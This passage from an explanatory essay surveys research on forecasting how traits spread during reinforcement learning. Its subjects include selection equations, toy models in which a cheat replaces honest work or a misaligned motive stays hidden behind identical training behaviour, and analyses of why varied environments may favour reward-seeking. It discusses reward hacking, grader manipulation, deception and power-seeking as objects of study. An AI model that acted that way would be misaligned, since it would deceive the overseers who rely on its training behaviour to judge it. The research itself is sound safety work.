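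Soubki and colleagues agree. They call the equation an accounting mechanism and say that a forecast would need a closure, an extra assumption that expresses the unknown quantities in terms of known ones. Physicists face the same problem with turbulence. The equation for the average flow includes a term that depends on the fluctuations, so they assume a form for that term and check it against experiments.

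Splitting a change in a trait into its parts can still be useful, even though it doesn't predict future changes. A chain of shops that tracks only its total profit can't tell whether a fall came from fewer customers or smaller purchases, and a developer who knows only that a model has become more sycophantic has a similar problem. If the split shows that selection is responsible, the developer can look for the rewarded responses that carried the trait.

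### What it takes to forecast a trait

The simplest closure uses the idealized update from the covariance formula for entropy, where each response's raw score rises by the learning rate η times its advantage. For small steps, ω is then about 1 + η times the advantage. If the trait is something a response either has or lacks, the selection term becomes

Δ*T* ≈ η · *T*(1 − *T*) · (*r*₁ − *r*₀)

where *r*₁ is the average reward of responses with the trait and *r*₀ is the average reward of those without it. Everything on the right can be measured before the update. In the flattery example, η is 1, *T* is 0.5 and the rewards are 0.4 and 0.2, which gives 0.05 again.

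If the gap between the rewards stays the same, the log-odds of the trait, ln[*T*/(1 − *T*)], rise by η times the gap at every step, and the trait follows an S-shaped curve. With a gap of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.1, a trait that starts in 1% of responses reaches 50% after 230 steps, and one that starts in 0.01% takes 460. Making a bad habit a hundred times rarer before training therefore only doubles the time it takes to reach half of responses, which makes this a fairly weak way to remove it.

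This formula gives the correct direction of change in the hint experiment. If the model otherwise guesses, *r*₀ is 25%, and *r*₁ is the accuracy of the hints. The gap is −15 points for the least reliable hints, zero for hints that are right 25% of the time, and at least 25 points for the other three conditions. Hint-following should therefore spread only in those three conditions, which is what happened. This would have been a decent prediction if someone had published it before the runs.

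The forecast could also go wrong if the model learned arithmetic. It would then get more answers right without the hint, so *r*₀ would rise, and the gap for hints with 50% accuracy would shrink and then turn negative. Predicting the trait over a long run therefore requires predicting how fast the model will acquire the skill that makes the trait unnecessary. The formula also assumes that training can adjust the probability of each response separately. In a real network, an update based on one response changes the probabilities of many others, including responses to prompts that were not in the batch.

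Before training, Soubki and colleagues measured correlations between internal features and right answers. These correlations are a modest forecast of the same type, because they predicted the general direction in which the features moved but not how far each would go. The researchers had picked ten features with unusually strong correlations, so the directions of typical features would be harder to predict.

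### The starting level of a trait

If two ways of getting the reward are equally good, the gap is zero, so the formula predicts that nothing changes. Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's condition before reinforcement learning affects the outcome, used a toy model to show that this prediction can be wrong.

The toy model uses ordinary policy gradient, which multiplies each response's advantage by its probability, since training reinforces common responses more often. Suppose responses A and B both earn 1 and C earns 0, with probabilities of 20%, 10% and 70%. A and B have the same advantage, 0.7. With a step size of 1, A's raw score rises by 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 and B's by 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. A was twice as likely as B before the update and is 2.15 times as likely after it, and the ratio keeps growing. Geodesic call this pattern "rich-get-richer" and prove that, with infinitely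 small steps, it occurs whenever two responses share the highest reward and one starts out more likely.

Under the idealized update, A would have stayed exactly twice as likely as B. The same responses thus gain on C under two standard algorithms, but which of them wins depends on the algorithm. Someone forecasting only the score can ignore this difference, but it could change the answer for someone forecasting traits.

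Chance also affects the outcome. When Geodesic started A and B at equal probabilities and used a limited number of samples per step, some runs ended with mostly A and others with mostly B. Smaller batches and larger steps widened the spread. Zhong saw the same kind of divergence in 60 runs from one starting point, though Geodesic's reward is external and fixed.

Another example involves unequal rewards. A model can attempt tasks honestly, which works 80% of the time, or use a cheat that always works. If both start out equally likely, the cheat takes over. If cheating starts out rare enough, the model learns the honest method first and looks well behaved for a while, but the cheat earns more reward and eventually replaces the honest method if training continues. With random sampling, the model sometimes happens to try the cheat early, and can then learn to cheat even from a starting point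 that would normally be safe for that amount of training.

In the most worrying example, Geodesic imagine a model that sometimes acts out of an aligned motive and sometimes out of a misaligned one. Both motives lead to exactly the same actions on training tasks, but only the aligned one leads to good actions elsewhere. Three runs that started with different mixtures of the two motives had identical learning curves in training, but only the run in which the aligned motive started out more common behaved well outside it. Forecasting this would have required measuring the mixture before training, on tasks where the motives lead to different actions.

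Geodesic caution that toy models do not prove that language models behave this way. They point to experiments by Barzdukas and colleagues (2026) that produced similar dynamics in language models, but the researchers had first deliberately trained the mixture of behaviours into those models. One test Geodesic propose would need fairly few resources. Researchers could teach a model a harmless quirk, such as calling software bugs "goblins" in its reasoning, vary how often it does so before reinforcement learning, and measure how often it does so afterwards.

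### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A model that learns to think about its grader can use that habit on any graded task, whereas a trick for one game helps only with that game. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes the underlying idea: training selects a cognitive pattern to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets it selected, and the outcome also depends on how likely the pattern was to begin with. *Physics of RL*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, expresses this as a system of equations.

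The toy model divides responses into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that do not. Each kind has its own skill level in every training environment, and three quantities decide which kind wins:

- The **skill gap** is the advantage in reward that one kind of response has at the start.
- **Learnability** is how fast a skill improves with practice. Each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it.
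- **Transfer** is how much a change in one environment carries over to others.

In a single environment, reward-seeking can become common if it starts ahead of ordinary skill and ordinary skill is slow to catch up, or if the two start equal and reward-seeking improves much faster. Otherwise, ordinary skill catches up, training stops favouring reward-seeking, and reward-seeking stays rare.

A cruder calculation shows why more environments could change the result. Suppose that reward-seeking starts at 1% of responses and its log-odds rise by 2 before ordinary skill catches up. It ends at about 7%. If there are instead three environments, and the tendency to seek reward transfers fully between them while ordinary skills do not transfer at all, each environment raises the log-odds by 2. The total rise is 6, and reward-seeking ends at 80%.

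In the post's model, reward-seeking needs more environments to win when its starting probability is lower. The relationship is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot, so it is approximately a power law. If a tenfold lower starting probability doubles the number of environments needed, a hundredfold lower one quadruples it. The author also simulated environments that differ from one another, representing them as points in a space with 4 or 100 dimensions, where skills transfer better between nearby points. Reward-seeking still increased with diversity, and the slopes were similar for different arrangements of the points.

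The exact shape is probably unreliable. In the cruder calculation, each tenfold reduction in the starting probability adds about one to the number of environments needed instead of multiplying it, so a starting probability of one in a million would require only seven environments. The result evidently depends heavily on the assumptions about transfer, and nobody has measured transfer between the environments that a leading developer uses.

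The author lists several other unrealistic assumptions. The model assumes that practising a task without reward-seeking doesn't improve performance on it with reward-seeking, that effects from different environments add up, and that every response falls into one of two classes. The general conclusion also requires reward-seeking to give an advantage on average and to transfer at least as well as ordinary skills. A commenter thought the model should include a penalty for maintaining skills. If a reward-seeker still needs the ordinary skill for each task, thinking about the grader may be extra work with no benefit. Another commenter thought it quite plausible that task-specific motives make the best strategies easier to find.

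To test the model, the author proposes building small language models in which researchers can set the skill gap and the starting probability. They would train each language model on single environments, then on groups of them, and check whether reward-seeking needs a smaller head start as the groups grow. The author thinks analysing existing training runs would be hopeless because too many things change at once.

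### Trait Selection Decomposition

On 3 December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a more general framework, called Trait Selection Decomposition. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents it as a way to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Arguments about why a trait spreads have mostly been qualitative. One researcher says that a model became deceptive because training rewarded deception, and another that it was deceptive to begin with, but neither can say how much each factor contributed. Van der Weij and colleagues hope that measuring these pressures will let developers remove the cause of a bad trait instead of training against the behaviour it produces. They report that the decomposition held in experiments across reinforcement learning pipelines and models.

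The framework also makes the testable prediction that spreading a fixed amount of training compute over more varied environments should favour strategies that work in many of them, such as reward-seeking.

*Physics of RL* assumes that training continues until nothing changes any more, so adding environments to its model also adds training. If compute is fixed instead, a developer could run 1,000 steps in one environment or 100 in each of ten. A trick that works in only one environment gets 1,000 steps of practice in the first case and 100 in the second. A strategy that works everywhere gets 1,000 steps either way, provided that it transfers. Adding environments therefore weakens the tricks that compete with the general strategy, even when the total amount of training stays the same.

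This is more useful to a developer than a law for one recipe, because it compares recipes nobody has run yet. So far it gives only the direction of the effect, not how much ten extra environments would increase reward-seeking. The rise in reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3 agrees with the idea but does not test it, since they did not vary the training environments. A cleaner test would be to train two copies of a model with the same compute, one on 10 environments and the other on 100, and compare their grader gaps.

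Developers want variety anyway, because a model trained on many kinds of task should be more useful. If the prediction is right, they can't simply avoid the problem by training on fewer kinds of task. They would have to change one of the other quantities, for example by making reward-seeking rarer beforehand or by fixing the grader flaws that give it an advantage. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, uses the framework from *Physics of RL* to separate changes to a model's actions from changes to its motives, and urges humility about how well anyone can currently predict how interventions will affect motives.

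### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see

All these formulas need an estimate of the trait's current level. If the trait is so rare that it never appears in the sample, the estimated covariance is zero, regardless of how training is affecting the trait.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues at Anthropic use a small test of a finished model to estimate what it will do when millions of people use it. They do not try to predict the effects of training.

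Their method relies on the fact that some queries are much more likely than others to produce bad behaviour. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model responds in the bad way. If the behaviour is writing a particular text, they can calculate this from the model's token probabilities, so they can detect chances far too small to observe by sampling. They then extrapolate from the highest probabilities in the test to the highest probability in a much larger set of queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood, suggests that −ln *p* should fall roughly as a power of *n*, where *p* is the highest probability among *n* queries.

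As an invented example, suppose the worst of 1,000 test queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, so −ln *p* is 13.8, and the fitted exponent is 0.1. For a million queries, which is 1,000 times as many, −ln *p* would be 13.8 × 1,000^−0.1 = 6.9, so the worst query would have a chance of about one in 1,000. Although the model looked almost perfectly safe in the test, someone who repeated that query a thousand times would probably see the behaviour.

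Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on behaviour such as helping with dangerous chemistry and acting to gain power, and could predict its emergence across up to three orders of magnitude in the number of queries. Most fitted laws for reinforcement learning have been tested successfully only over much shorter extrapolations. However, the forecasts are sensitive to the exponent. In the invented example, raising it from 0.08 to 0.12 raises the chance from about one in 2,800 to about one in 400. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of query as the testers did, which is doubtful if some users are trying to make the model misbehave.

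Like the law for pass@k, this law describes a fixed model, and another round of training could change both the exponent and the worst query. It could still help forecast training, because it estimates how common a rare habit is at the start, which is one of the inputs to the selection equations.

### Choosing the trait

Every method here requires someone to decide first what to measure. Soubki and colleagues could track hint-copying because they had written a rule that detects it. If the same training had also made the model ruder, they would not have learned this from their calculations.

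Their internal features are a partial exception. The researchers chose most of the 15 features by their correlation with reward, and never established what the 15 stood for. A developer could in principle track all 32,768 features in this way and list those that training is selecting for. But someone would still have to work out what the listed features mean, and the list might miss a disposition that involves many features at once, or none that the autoencoder has found.

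Even a trait with a name can be hard to define. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of motives that would do equally well in training, and that the boundaries between them are blurry. For example, one model might want a high reward, and another might want its present behaviour to survive the next update. The grader would rate both highly, but a scorer that looks for reasoning about reward could miss the second. A commenter on *Physics of RL* asked whether reward-seeking could be defined as whatever generalizes across environments, then rejected the idea because arithmetic generalizes too. Another commenter thought the post conflated planning ahead with treating the grading process as something to manipulate.

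These distinctions matter because if a scorer counts two motives as one trait, *r*₁ is an average over both and can drift just because the mixture changes. The forecast would then fail even if each motive followed its own equation. Belyaev did not have this difficulty with his foxes, since anyone could see their floppy ears, whereas a model's tendency to break promises when it thinks nobody will check is much easier to overlook.
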